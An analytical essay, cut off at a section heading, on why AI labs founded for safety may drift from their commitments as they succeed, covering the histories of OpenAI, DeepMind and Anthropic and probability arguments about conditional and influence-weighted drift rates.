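# Why a safety-motivated AI lab's chance of drifting rises with its success

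## What drift means and which labs the question concerns

A safety-motivated lab is an AI developer whose founders gave reducing the dangers of advanced AI as a main reason for starting it. The best-known examples are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the world's most capable AI systems. Their founders thought that advanced AI could do great harm, and that developers who took the danger seriously would handle it better than those who did not.

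Someone who starts or funds a safety-motivated AI lab needs it to become important enough for its decisions to affect how AI turns out, and to still be acting on its safety aim when it gets there. A lab that stays small changes little, even if it keeps its principles. But if it abandons them on the way to becoming a leading lab, it may leave things worse than if it had never existed, because its backers will have helped create one more strong competitor. The backers therefore have to judge whether becoming important makes a lab less likely to keep to its aim.

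Success can be technical or commercial. Technical success means reaching the frontier, the small group of developers whose models are at or near the best in the world at a given time. Commercial success means large revenue and a high valuation. The two tend to occur together, because frontier models are expensive to build and good models sell, but a lab can have one without the other. DeepMind, for example, does frontier work as a division of Google and has no share price of its own.

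### What counts as drift

Drift is a lasting move away from a lab's founding safety commitments, one that its mission as first stated would not justify. The term comes from research on organisations with a social purpose. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, define mission drift as a break that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they think it stands for. In one of their examples, the Nobel laureate Muhammad Yunus accused several microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people, of drifting toward profit. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined a related term, amoral drift, for the way market pressure leads companies to drop social commitments. A 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, applies their idea to OpenAI and Anthropic.

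Under the definition used here, whether a lab has drifted does not depend on whether outsiders think it has, or on whether anyone intended the change. *Anchors Aweigh?* (Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz, 2020), a reply to Grimes and his co-authors, points out that earlier researchers saw drift as slow and unintended, and often visible only in retrospect. It raises the concern that counting deliberate shifts makes drift hard to distinguish from ordinary strategic change. That may be a fair complaint for a theory of organisations, but deliberate shifts count here because a funder who paid for a safety commitment loses it whether or not the lab meant to abandon it.

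A safety mission can itself call for some changes that look like drift. OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 to strongly encourage researchers to publish, and the lab's 2016 tax filing included a sentence about wanting to share its plans and capabilities openly. The 2018 filing omitted that sentence. But if publishing powerful methods is dangerous, a lab that exists for safety's sake ought to publish less as its methods improve. The founding statement left room for this. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted it in full, including the founders' wish for AI to be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The copy on OpenAI's own site now reads "as possible", without "safely". The missing word helps OpenAI's case because it shows that the founders allowed for a retreat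 from openness that otherwise looks like a broken promise. Secrecy also has commercial value, however, so the word shows only that a safety reason was available, and it would take further evidence to show that OpenAI acted for that reason.

A broken promise may also be too small to count as drift. If a lab promises to publish a safety report within thirty days and takes forty, it has broken its promise, but people can still act on the report. Many changes of wording are also too small, including two that, taken alone, made no one less safe. Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's tax filings year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that in 2020 the company cut "as a whole" from the phrase "benefit humanity as a whole". Anthropic's 2021 incorporation papers gave its purpose as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions, which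 Willison also quotes, give it as "the long term benefit of humanity".

Drift also differs from a low standard of safety, because it measures distance from the lab's own starting point. A company that never promised anything can be reckless for years without drifting. A lab that promised a great deal can remain more careful than its rivals even after drifting a long way. A lab can also keep every founding commitment and still be unsafe, if the founders wrote the commitments for much weaker systems than it now builds. A regulator would care mostly about the absolute standard, but drift matters to the founders and funders because they chose this lab over other uses of their effort based on what it said it would do.

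### Three labs and their legal forms

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 as a private company. It fits the definition of a safety-motivated lab less neatly than the other two, because its founders published no safety mission comparable to OpenAI's and expressed the motive mainly in individual statements. Legg, for example, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Google bought the company in 2014. In August 2026 Hassabis handed day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the division's chief technology officer, who now runs development of Google's flagship Gemini models, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google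 DeepMind CEO role* that the restructuring followed model delays and several prominent departures. DeepMind is thus a frontier lab inside a listed company whose shareholders never agreed to a safety mission.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. In the statement that Conn reprinted, its founders set out to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They added that it was hard to fathom how much damage human-level AI could do if built or used incorrectly, and that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and generally only the directors or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

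In 2019 OpenAI placed a for-profit subsidiary under the control of its nonprofit to raise capital. OpenAI called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and any returns above that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for investors was up to 100 times their money. At that multiple, Microsoft could have earned $1.3 trillion on its $13 billion before reaching the cap, so the cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became one of the largest companies on earth.

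OpenAI removed that ceiling in October 2025, when the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock, and the parent took the name OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares at the time of the change, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. In *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, concluded that the nonprofit had given up nearly three-quarters of its control, referring to its share of the stock. But the Foundation alone appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board and can replace them at any time. How much that power matters depends on who holds it, and at the time of the change almost the same people sat on both boards. By November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a reported valuation of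 $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, also requires directors to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The directors decide how much weight to give each, and courts rarely second-guess a decision made with care and without a conflict of interest. Only shareholders who own at least 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce the balance. The form therefore protects a board that wants to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make a board do so. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that it gives directors "a flexibility, not a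 mandate". Adopting the form also doesn't show that a lab is safety-motivated. OpenAI, explaining its own plan to adopt it, called it the standard for-profit structure for labs such as Anthropic and X.ai, Elon Musk's AI company.

Anthropic has had this form from the start. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, saying they wanted a company that put safety first. They planned from early on to build frontier models. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven, told Vox in 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the ability to run experiments on such models, and Anthropic's leaders concluded that they had to build the models themselves and raise the money to do it. The company was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on the stock market, in November 2026. That day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pull between safety and faster AI one of the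 "central tensions at the heart of the company", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

Anthropic's founders thought the corporate form was not enough because it permits directors to consider the public but makes them answerable only to shareholders (Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock that pays no dividends and that the trustees cannot sell. Under the 2023 design, the stock gives the trust the right, acquired in stages, to elect and remove three of the company's five directors. The trustees own no equity in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The aim is for a majority of the board to be chosen by people who gain nothing from a higher share price.

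### A test for drift, and where it is hard to apply

One can test whether a change is drift by asking whether the founders would have accepted it, when they founded the lab, as serving the mission. The evidence has to be what they wrote and said at the time, because founders who now hold valuable shares or run a rival are unreliable sources on what they would once have agreed to.

OpenAI's mission statement is a good test case. In its tax filings from 2016 onward, the lab described helping to build "safe AI technology" and being free of any need for financial return. In the filing for 2024, it replaced all this with one sentence stating that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Much of the press coverage focused on the removal of the word "safely". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed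 its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the word had appeared in every earlier filing, but Willison's comparison shows that OpenAI added it only in 2022. The 2024 filing was still the first to leave out safe AI entirely, because every earlier one mentioned it in some form.

Ebrahim reads the deletion as a signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. OpenAI's explanation, which Gioino quotes, is that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The test gives a fairly clear answer on financial independence. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that freedom from financial obligations would let them concentrate on human benefit, so a lab that gives up that freedom has given up a safeguard its founders valued, whatever replaces it. The wording is much less conclusive about safety itself. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*,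 Delaware's attorney general approved the new structure on condition that OpenAI Group's directors ignore stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security issues, and that a committee of the nonprofit keep the power to halt a release. Those binding conditions matter more than a word in a tax form, and what the directors do under them matters more still.

Drift is harder to judge when the founders disagree. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, with whom he had co-chaired it at its founding, alleging that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission by commercialising its technology with Microsoft. Both men can cite the founding statement in their support, because its phrase "most likely to benefit humanity" rules out very little. In 2015 the founders also had no view on what a lab should do if research came to cost many billions of dollars, because they expected to spend only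 a tiny fraction of their $1 billion in the first few years.

Drift is harder to identify in a lab with more than one aim. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues argue that when an organisation merges several missions into one, observers have no clear reference point for drift, since a shift that neglects one aim now may advance it later. They use microfinance as an example. Yunus objected when lenders became for-profit companies, but his criticism lost force once the lenders argued that only outside capital would let them reach poor people in large numbers. Anthropic's case for building frontier models is similar, since raising money, competing and releasing products that pay for research are all consistent with its founding plan.

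If influence at the frontier serves safety, then nearly anything that preserves the lab's position can be justified as serving safety, including dropping a particular safeguard. The test remains useful only if one asks, for each commitment, whether the founders offered it as a means that later managers could trade away or as a limit on what the lab would do to stay ahead. Founding documents seldom make this clear, and a funder would do well to get it in writing before the lab becomes valuable.

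### Why success might matter, and what a base rate is

Four pressures could make a lab more likely to drift as it succeeds: its need for capital, its investors' leverage, competition with other labs, and its employees' equity. A funder estimating the risk would normally start with a base rate, then adjust it for the particular lab. The natural base rate here is the average drift rate, the share of all safety-motivated labs that drift, whether or not they succeed. It is hard to estimate, partly because there have been few such labs and partly because the ones outsiders have studied closely, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all reached the frontier. The average should also include a lab that started with the same aim but ran out of money in its second year, and such a lab may never have faced an offer that tested its commitments.

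## Why an average drift rate understates the risk where a lab matters most

If labs that reach the frontier drift more often than labs that don't, a funder who relies on the average drift rate will underestimate the risk. Frontier labs are a small part of the population, so they barely affect the average, but they have most of the influence over how AI turns out. The underestimate can be large enough to make a harmful project look worth funding. The argument uses only elementary probability. It shows what follows if drift and success go together, but doesn't establish that they do. Numbers without a named source are illustrative, not estimates for real labs.

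### The average and the conditional rate

Let D be the event that a safety-motivated lab drifts, and F the event that it reaches the frontier. P(D) is then the average drift rate and P(F) is the share of labs that reach the frontier. P(D|F), read as "the probability of D given F", is the conditional drift rate, the share that drift among labs that reach the frontier. P(D|not F) is the share that drift among all the others. Every lab belongs to one group or the other, so the average drift rate is a mixture of the two groups' rates, weighted by their sizes:

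P(D) = P(D|F) × P(F) + P(D|not F) × (1 − P(F))

Suppose that one lab in ten reaches the frontier, that 70 percent of those labs drift, and that 20 percent of the rest do. The average is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, which comes to 0.25. In an illustrative population of 100 labs, the counts are these:

| | Drifted | Faithful | All labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the frontier | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Did not reach it | 18 | 72 | 90 |
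| All labs | 25 | 75 | 100 |

If a quarter of all safety-motivated labs drift, a funder who applied that rate to the ten labs at the frontier would badly underestimate their risk of drifting.

The average alone says very little about the conditional rate. Labs that both reach the frontier and drift can't outnumber the labs that drift, so P(D|F) × P(F) is at most P(D). That gives an upper limit of P(D)/P(F), or 1 if the ratio is larger than 1. The lower limit comes from asking how many drifted labs could fit outside the frontier. If there are more drifted labs than non-frontier labs, the surplus must be at the frontier, and the surplus is P(D) − (1 − P(F)) of the whole population. Dividing by P(F) gives the full range:

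max(0, (P(D) + P(F) − 1)/P(F)) ≤ P(D|F) ≤ min(1, P(D)/P(F))

With P(D) = 0.25 and P(F) = 0.1, the left fraction is −6.5 and the right one is 2.5, so the conditional rate can be anything from 0 to 1. In a group of 100 labs, all 25 that drifted could be among the 90 that never reached the frontier, or all ten frontier labs could have drifted along with 15 others. When one lab in ten reaches the frontier, the average narrows the range only if it is below 10 percent or above 90 percent. For example, an average of 5 percent would mean that at most half of the frontier labs had drifted.

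Studying the labs that failed would not help much either. If the average stays at 25 percent while the conditional rate goes from 0 to 100 percent, the rate among the other labs only falls from 28 percent to 17 percent. One could subtract the failed labs' drift from the total and attribute the remainder to the frontier, but in this example an error of one percentage point in the average would move the frontier estimate by ten points. Finding out how often frontier labs drift requires studying frontier labs, and there have been only a few.

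### Weighting each lab by its influence

Influence comes in degrees, so a more general version replaces the split between frontier and non-frontier labs with a number I for each lab's influence on how AI turns out, measured in any unit. D is now 1 if the lab drifts and 0 if it stays faithful, and E[ ] is the average over all labs. The impact-weighted drift rate is E[DI]/E[I], the share of the labs' total influence that belongs to labs that drifted.

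The link to the ordinary average comes from the definition of covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. The covariance of drift and influence is Cov(D, I) = E[DI] − E[D] × E[I]. Since E[D] is just P(D), moving terms around and dividing by E[I] gives

E[DI]/E[I] = P(D) + Cov(D, I)/E[I]

The second term on the right is the correction a funder omits by using the plain average. It is positive when drifted labs have more influence on average than faithful ones, and zero when the two groups have the same average influence.

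Suppose, again for illustration, that each frontier lab has an influence of 100 and every other lab has an influence of 1. The ten frontier labs in the table then have 1,000 units of influence and the other 90 labs have 90, for a total of 1,090. The seven drifted frontier labs hold 700 units and the eighteen drifted smaller labs hold 18, so drifted labs hold 718 units, or about 66 percent of the total. In the formula, E[I] is 10.9 and the covariance is about 4.46. Dividing the covariance by E[I] gives about 41 percentage points, which are added to the average drift rate of 25 percent.

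The result does not depend much on the assumption that a frontier lab has 100 times the influence of another lab. At ten times the influence, the impact-weighted rate is 46 percent, and at a thousand times it is just under 70 percent. When influence depends only on whether a lab is at the frontier, the impact-weighted rate can't exceed the conditional rate, because it is a weighted average of that rate and the lower rate for other labs. It could be higher if some frontier labs had more influence than others and the most influential were the most likely to drift.

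Economists use the same identity to study productivity. An industry's productivity, with each firm weighted by its size, equals the plain average across firms plus a covariance between size and productivity. *Cross-Country Differences in Productivity* (Bartelsman, Haltiwanger and Scarpetta, 2013) measured the covariance term in the United States and seven European countries. In the average American manufacturing industry, the term was large enough to make productivity an estimated 50 percent higher than if workers had been spread across firms at random. It was about half as large in Western Europe. In the formerly communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe, it was close to zero or negative when they began moving to a market economy, and it grew during the 1990s.

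Bartelsman and colleagues attribute much of this variation to policies that keep resources from flowing to the more productive firms. Their findings aren't about AI labs, but they show that the formula alone doesn't determine the sign or size of such a correction, which depends on what the surrounding market and laws reward. A covariance between drift and influence could likewise be large under one set of rules and disappear under another.

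Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) weighs AI scenarios by their stakes as well as their likelihood. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and separates the probability of each from its leverage, which is the good a person's work would do if that scenario came about. It tentatively estimates that a future in which people avoid an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027. On the upper estimate, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to reduce it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have greater leverage there. The most likely scenario is therefore not always the one to plan for. Similarly, a new lab will most likely never reach the frontier, but a funder should care most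 about its conduct in the unlikely case that it does.

### How the choice of rate can reverse a decision

Take a funder deciding whether to back a new lab that has a 10 percent chance of reaching the frontier. Say that a faithful frontier lab is worth +1 and a drifted one −1, compared with a world in which nobody founded the lab, and that a lab that never reaches the frontier is worth nothing either way. If the funder assumes that the average drift rate of 25 percent applies at the frontier, the lab's expected value is

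0.1 × (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1) = +0.05

With the conditional rate of 70 percent it is

0.1 × (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1) = −0.04

The funder would back the lab on the first calculation and turn it down on the second, though nothing about the lab has changed.

More generally, let g be the gain from a faithful frontier lab, l the loss from a drifted one, and p the drift rate at the frontier. Backing the lab is worthwhile when (1 − p) × g exceeds p × l, which happens when p is below the break-even rate of g/(g + l). That rate is 50 percent when the gain and the loss are equal, 25 percent when the loss is three times the gain, and 80 percent when the loss is a quarter of the gain.

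The break-even rate doesn't depend on the lab's chance of reaching the frontier. Raising that chance increases the size of the expected gain or loss from backing the lab, but it can't turn a loss into a gain, or the reverse, unless it also changes p. A funder therefore can't excuse a high drift rate by arguing that the lab will probably fail, since the money achieves nothing if it does. The average is no use to someone deciding whether to work for a lab that is already at the frontier.

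The choice between the average rate of 25 percent and the conditional rate of 70 percent matters only if the break-even rate is between them, which happens when the loss from a drifted lab is between about 0.43 and 3 times the gain from a faithful one. If the loss is larger than that, the project fails even at the average rate, and if it is smaller, the project passes even at the conditional rate.

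Estimating l is probably harder than estimating p. A frontier lab that drifts becomes another strong competitor, and it uses talent and money that its backers provided for safety. But it may also take customers and researchers from a company that was never careful. If the lab ends up about as careful as the company it displaced, l is near zero and the break-even rate is near 100 percent. If it remains more careful than that company even after drifting, l is negative, and the chance of drift is no reason for the funder not to back it. Two people can therefore agree that 70 percent of frontier labs drift and still disagree about whether founding one is a mistake.

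### Years of exposure and labs that nobody tested

A drift rate means little without a period of time attached. The simplest model gives a lab the same chance h of drifting in each year, provided that it has not drifted already. Since drift is lasting by definition, a lab is still faithful after n years only if it got through every one of them, so its chance of having drifted by then is

1 − (1 − h)^n

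A yearly risk of 5 percent gives 23 percent over five years. A yearly risk of 25 percent gives 76 percent.

The model's weak point is that it assumes the same risk every year. Todd's *More empirical data on value drift* (2020) reviews how often people drop out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. One very rough estimate, from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, was 5 percent a year, which again gives 23 percent over five years. Todd warns against projecting early rates forward, because people who have stayed for ten years are much less likely to leave in the next year than people who joined last year. For the most committed members, the review suggests a loss of about 10 percent in the first five years and 7 percent in the next five.

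A lab's yearly risk of drifting may rise as success brings larger sums and stronger rivals. If the risk is 5 percent a year for five years while the lab is small, then 25 percent a year for five years at the frontier, the lab's chance of drifting over the decade is 82 percent. Someone who studied only the first five years of many such labs would find that 23 percent had drifted and, assuming the yearly risk stayed constant, would predict 40 percent for the decade.

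How long a lab survives also distorts the average, because a lab that closes before drifting counts as faithful. Suppose all 100 labs face the same 5 percent yearly risk, but 90 close after two years, while the other ten reach the frontier and run for five years. About 10 percent of the short-lived labs drift before closing, compared with 23 percent of the frontier labs, and the average is 11 percent. The frontier labs are about twice as likely to drift as the average lab only because they stay open longer.

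Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a trial early, which they handle by counting each patient only for the time they were under observation. For labs, this means dividing the number that drifted by the total years in which labs were open and still faithful. In this example, this gives the true yearly risk of about 5 percent, and the apparent difference between frontier labs and the rest disappears.

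It would be better to count the times when keeping a commitment would have required a lab to give something up than to count years, since some years bring no such test. A lab with no investors can't give in to investors, and a promise to withhold a dangerous model requires no sacrifice until the lab has one. If a lab has a 10 percent chance of giving way at each test, its chance of having drifted is 10 percent after one test and 65 percent after ten. Two labs with equally firm principles could then end up with very different records because one became successful enough to face more tests. Outsiders can seldom count these tests, since labs rarely announce the offers they turned down.

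Frontier labs that are still faithful could drift later. If drift is lasting, the share of a fixed group of labs that has drifted can't fall over time, so the drift rate observed so far among frontier labs is a minimum for that group.

### Three explanations for the same numbers

A high drift rate among frontier labs, P(D|F), does not show that success makes labs drift. In the illustrative table, frontier labs are 3.5 times as likely to drift as other labs, but drifted labs are also seven times as likely to reach the frontier as faithful ones (28 percent against 4 percent). Success could cause drift, drift could cause success, or a third factor could cause both. Each would raise P(D|F), but a funder would need to respond differently to each.

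**Success causes drift.** On this account, a lab starts out sincere, but the money, investors, rivals and valuable shares that come with success weaken its commitments. A commenter in a forum discussion of *When AI builds itself* applied the idea to Anthropic. The commenter thought the simplest explanation for why its founders are now racing toward AI that improves itself was that they "got closer to money and power". This is an outsider's guess about their motives. The founders might instead have changed their minds about the danger, or they might have planned all along to build the strongest models, as Anthropic's account of its early strategy suggests.

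If success causes drift, it makes sense to protect a lab's decisions from the rewards that success brings. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years on teams preparing for AI smarter than people, recommends in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the most important decisions include people who have no money or power at stake. A funder could also ask for safeguards that become stronger as the lab's revenue or valuation grows, since the risk would be growing too.

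**Loosened commitments help a lab succeed.** In this account, drift comes before success. Labs that give up restrictive promises move faster and raise more money, so they come to dominate the frontier. Hermle gave the best-developed version of this argument in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (July 2024), under the heading "Only Profit-Maximizers Stay At The Frontier". Hermle argues that even the most safety-minded lab has to stay at the frontier to understand the newest models, attract talent and justify investment in computing power. That takes enormous sums, which come mostly from large technology companies that want a return. Such a company would be unwise to spend billions on a model that the lab might refuse to release for altruistic reasons when it could fund a less scrupulous lab or build its own. So a lab that does not behave like a profit-maximiser loses its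 computing power, and another lab takes its place.

The argument combines two mechanisms, causation and selection. Investors may change how a lab behaves, in which case success, or the pursuit of it, causes drift. Or they may fund a rival instead, in which case the lab does not drift but is selected out by falling behind the frontier. Hermle expects one or the other to happen, and either would leave only profit-maximisers at the frontier.

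A lab can make some sacrifices to keep its commitments and still stay at the frontier. A commenter on *Why AI safety should be for-profit* points out that Anthropic refused a demand from the US Secretary of War to remove safeguards from its models, with a $200 million contract at stake and the threat of being designated a "supply chain risk". Anthropic is still at the frontier. But $200 million is small next to the billions that investors spend on frontier models, so it may still be true that labs can make modest sacrifices but not ones that would lose them their position.

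Timing can help separate selection from the effects of success. If a lab reached the frontier by loosening its commitments, it must have loosened them first. Anthropic was already at the frontier in 2026 when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its more capable models need. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the revision replaced commitments with statements of intent and ended an experiment in voluntary self-government, though it grants that Anthropic had reserved the right to make the change. The revision can't explain how Anthropic reached the frontier. It could still be part of how Anthropic stays there, because competition can also remove a lab from the frontier, so timing alone can't rule out selection.

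If selection is the main cause, a stricter charter for one lab may do little good. It would keep that lab faithful to its mission but make it less likely to be influential, and a less careful company would take its place. The remedy would have to apply to every competitor at once, most obviously through law. Hermle therefore wants the public to pay more attention to policymakers and regulation, and less to changes on company boards.

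**Founders' ambition may cause both success and drift.** Very ambitious founders may be better at raising money and recruiting, and also readier to set aside a promise that gets in their way. Success and drift would then occur together even if neither affected the other. Suppose that 25 of the 100 labs have such founders, that 40 percent of these labs reach the frontier, and that 70 percent drift whether or not they reach it. None of the other 75 labs reaches the frontier, and 10 percent of them drift. On average this gives ten frontier labs, of which seven drift, and 90 others, of which 18 drift. These are the counts in the table, even though reaching the frontier has no effect on any lab's behaviour in this example.

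A funder who believed this would examine the founders closely and give less weight to what happens later. But in the example, the founders who keep their promises never reach the frontier, so choosing them lowers the drift rate but sacrifices influence. The alternative is to back ambitious founders and limit their power from the start. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that top-level governance needs support from internal safety bodies, modeled on independent government agencies, that report directly to the board and that the chief executive does not control. Such bodies might also help against the pressures of success, but they matter most when the danger comes from one person's drive.

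The explanations also differ in what they imply for a lab that a funder pushes to the frontier. Suppose a donor gives one of the 75 labs with less ambitious founders enough money to reach the frontier. If ambition causes drift, this lab's risk stays at 10 percent, despite the conditional rate of 70 percent. If success causes drift, the donor's money will raise the risk. The conditional rate describes labs that reached the frontier in the usual way, so it may not apply to a lab that got there because of a funder.

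### Where the argument fails

The argument applies only to an average over all labs, so it gives no reason to adjust a figure that already describes the frontier. It is easy to adjust such a figure by mistake, because most of what outsiders know about drift concerns the largest labs. For example, *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, collects inconsistent statements and broken promises by major AI companies. A rate based on those companies would already be an estimate of P(D|F), so raising it to allow for success would count success twice. The collection alone can't supply that rate, because it lists the promises companies broke but not the ones they kept.

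The average drift rate is also closer to the rate for frontier labs when most labs reach the frontier. If nine labs in ten did, and the rates were still 70 percent for those labs and 20 percent for the rest, the average would be 65 percent, which is close enough to 70 percent for most purposes.

Influence may be less concentrated than the example assumes. A small lab can have a lot of influence if it invents a safety technique that every large developer adopts, or trains people who later run safety teams elsewhere. If a frontier lab had only twice the influence of any other lab, the impact-weighted rate would be 29 percent, close to the average of 25 percent.

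Some of the apparent difference in drift between frontier labs and the rest could arise because people watch frontier labs more closely. Journalists compare successive versions of OpenAI's tax filings, but few people would notice if a ten-person lab dropped a line from its website. Suppose that 25 percent of labs drift in both groups, and that observers notice 90 percent of cases at the frontier and 40 percent elsewhere. They would record drift rates of 22.5 percent and 10 percent, and would wrongly conclude that successful labs drift more often.

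If drift and influence are uncorrelated, their covariance is zero and the average drift rate equals the impact-weighted rate, so the argument fails. If the correlation is negative, perhaps because a rich lab can afford to refuse what a poor one has to accept, the average overstates the risk. Suppose that only 10 percent of frontier labs drift and the average is still 25 percent, so about 27 percent of the other labs must drift. With influence of 100 and 1 as before, the impact-weighted rate is 11 percent, and a funder who used the average would be too pessimistic.

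In Todd's review, the more influential people were less likely to drift. Of 69 people on the attendance list of a 2014 effective altruism retreat, about ten, or 14 percent, had dropped out six years later. Only one of the 24 speakers had dropped out, compared with 20 percent of the other attendees. Counting each speaker as having ten times the influence of another attendee, a figure chosen only for illustration, gives an impact-weighted rate of about 7 percent, half the plain average. But the sample is small. The speakers' friends and colleagues also mostly shared their aims, which Todd thinks is the main thing that keeps people involved, and no investors were offering the speakers billions of dollars to change course.

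## How the cost of frontier models creates dependence on outside money

The need for capital comes first among the four pressures because the others partly follow from it. A better model needs more computing power, which soon costs more than donors will give. The lab then sells shares, or sells itself to a richer company. As it grows, it signs contracts for computing capacity years in advance. It can meet the payments only if its revenue keeps rising, so it has to keep releasing competitive models and loses a great deal of money whenever it holds one back.

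### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise nearly sixfold in two years and about a thousandfold in eight. The estimate covers the computing for the final training run, but a lab also pays for experiments and failed runs.

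Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026 in the prospectus it had to issue before selling shares to the public, give a fuller and more recent figure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier. That is about $1 billion a month, as much as OpenAI's backers pledged in total in 2015. The figure isn't the cost of a single model. Anthropic doesn't publish the split, so Tom's Hardware subtracted the cost of serving customers from the total computing bill of $8.95 billion.

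High training costs matter more because models lose their commercial value quickly. The price of processing text with AI has fallen 97 percent since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar data in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Grandhi (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* that models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. That figure overstates how much revenue depends on new releases, since many of those customers had presumably switched from an older Claude model and would have kept using it for a while if nothing newer had appeared.

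### DeepMind sells itself to Google

DeepMind's founders covered the cost of their research by selling the company to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. They obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for military purposes. Google then funded research that cost far more than it earned. In 2019 alone, DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt.

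The sale also gave Google the final say over DeepMind's legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's managers had spent years negotiating for an independent structure of the kind nonprofits use, arguing that a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. DeepMind probably had little bargaining power, since no one else was paying for its research.

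In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In the post announcing the new principles, Hassabis and a co-author cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The change goes against what DeepMind's founders asked for when they sold the company, but it is weak evidence that the need for capital caused drift. The pledge covered all of Google, and Hassabis defended the new policy in public, so he may simply have changed his mind. But the sale did mean that DeepMind could not have kept the pledge in force on its own, whatever its founders thought.

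### OpenAI runs out of donors

OpenAI's founders planned to use donations to build a counterweight to Google. Musk supplied most of the early money, but he gave only about $40 million of the $1 billion he had publicly pledged, Mint reported from the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against the company. Testimony and emails from the trial show how the founders came to think donations would not be enough.

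In August 2017, an OpenAI system beat a top professional at Dota 2, a complex multiplayer video game. Altman testified that right after the win, Musk said they needed to get more serious and find "way more capital". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the jury that the win started the discussion about a for-profit company because it had convinced them that progress in AI requires a big computer, according to the Associated Press report carried by WTOP.

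OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed money but disagreed about who would control the company that raised it. Musk wanted a controlling share, and the others refused. He later tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla, which they also resisted, and he left the board in 2018. In an email that year, he told his co-founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough to compete with Google and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately."

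In 2019 OpenAI set up its capped-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. Microsoft wanted a way to compete with Google in AI research, though Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, testified that most people at the company had been very skeptical of OpenAI's claims. OpenAI had said that more data and computing power would make its systems far more capable, and Scott described the projects it wanted, such as giant data centers, as "very capital-intensive". Microsoft became both OpenAI's investor and its supplier. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

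Musk's email is better evidence of the need for capital than Altman's testimony, because Altman had an interest in telling the jury that OpenAI had no choice. Musk wrote the email years before he sued, and it hurts his case. He accused OpenAI of abandoning charity, but in the email he insisted that it needed more money than any charity was likely to raise. The email does not show that OpenAI had to become a for-profit company on the terms it chose, and the witnesses disagreed about how much the founders also wanted the profits.

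The trial ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. An advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case on that ground.

### Anthropic's investors and its computing contracts

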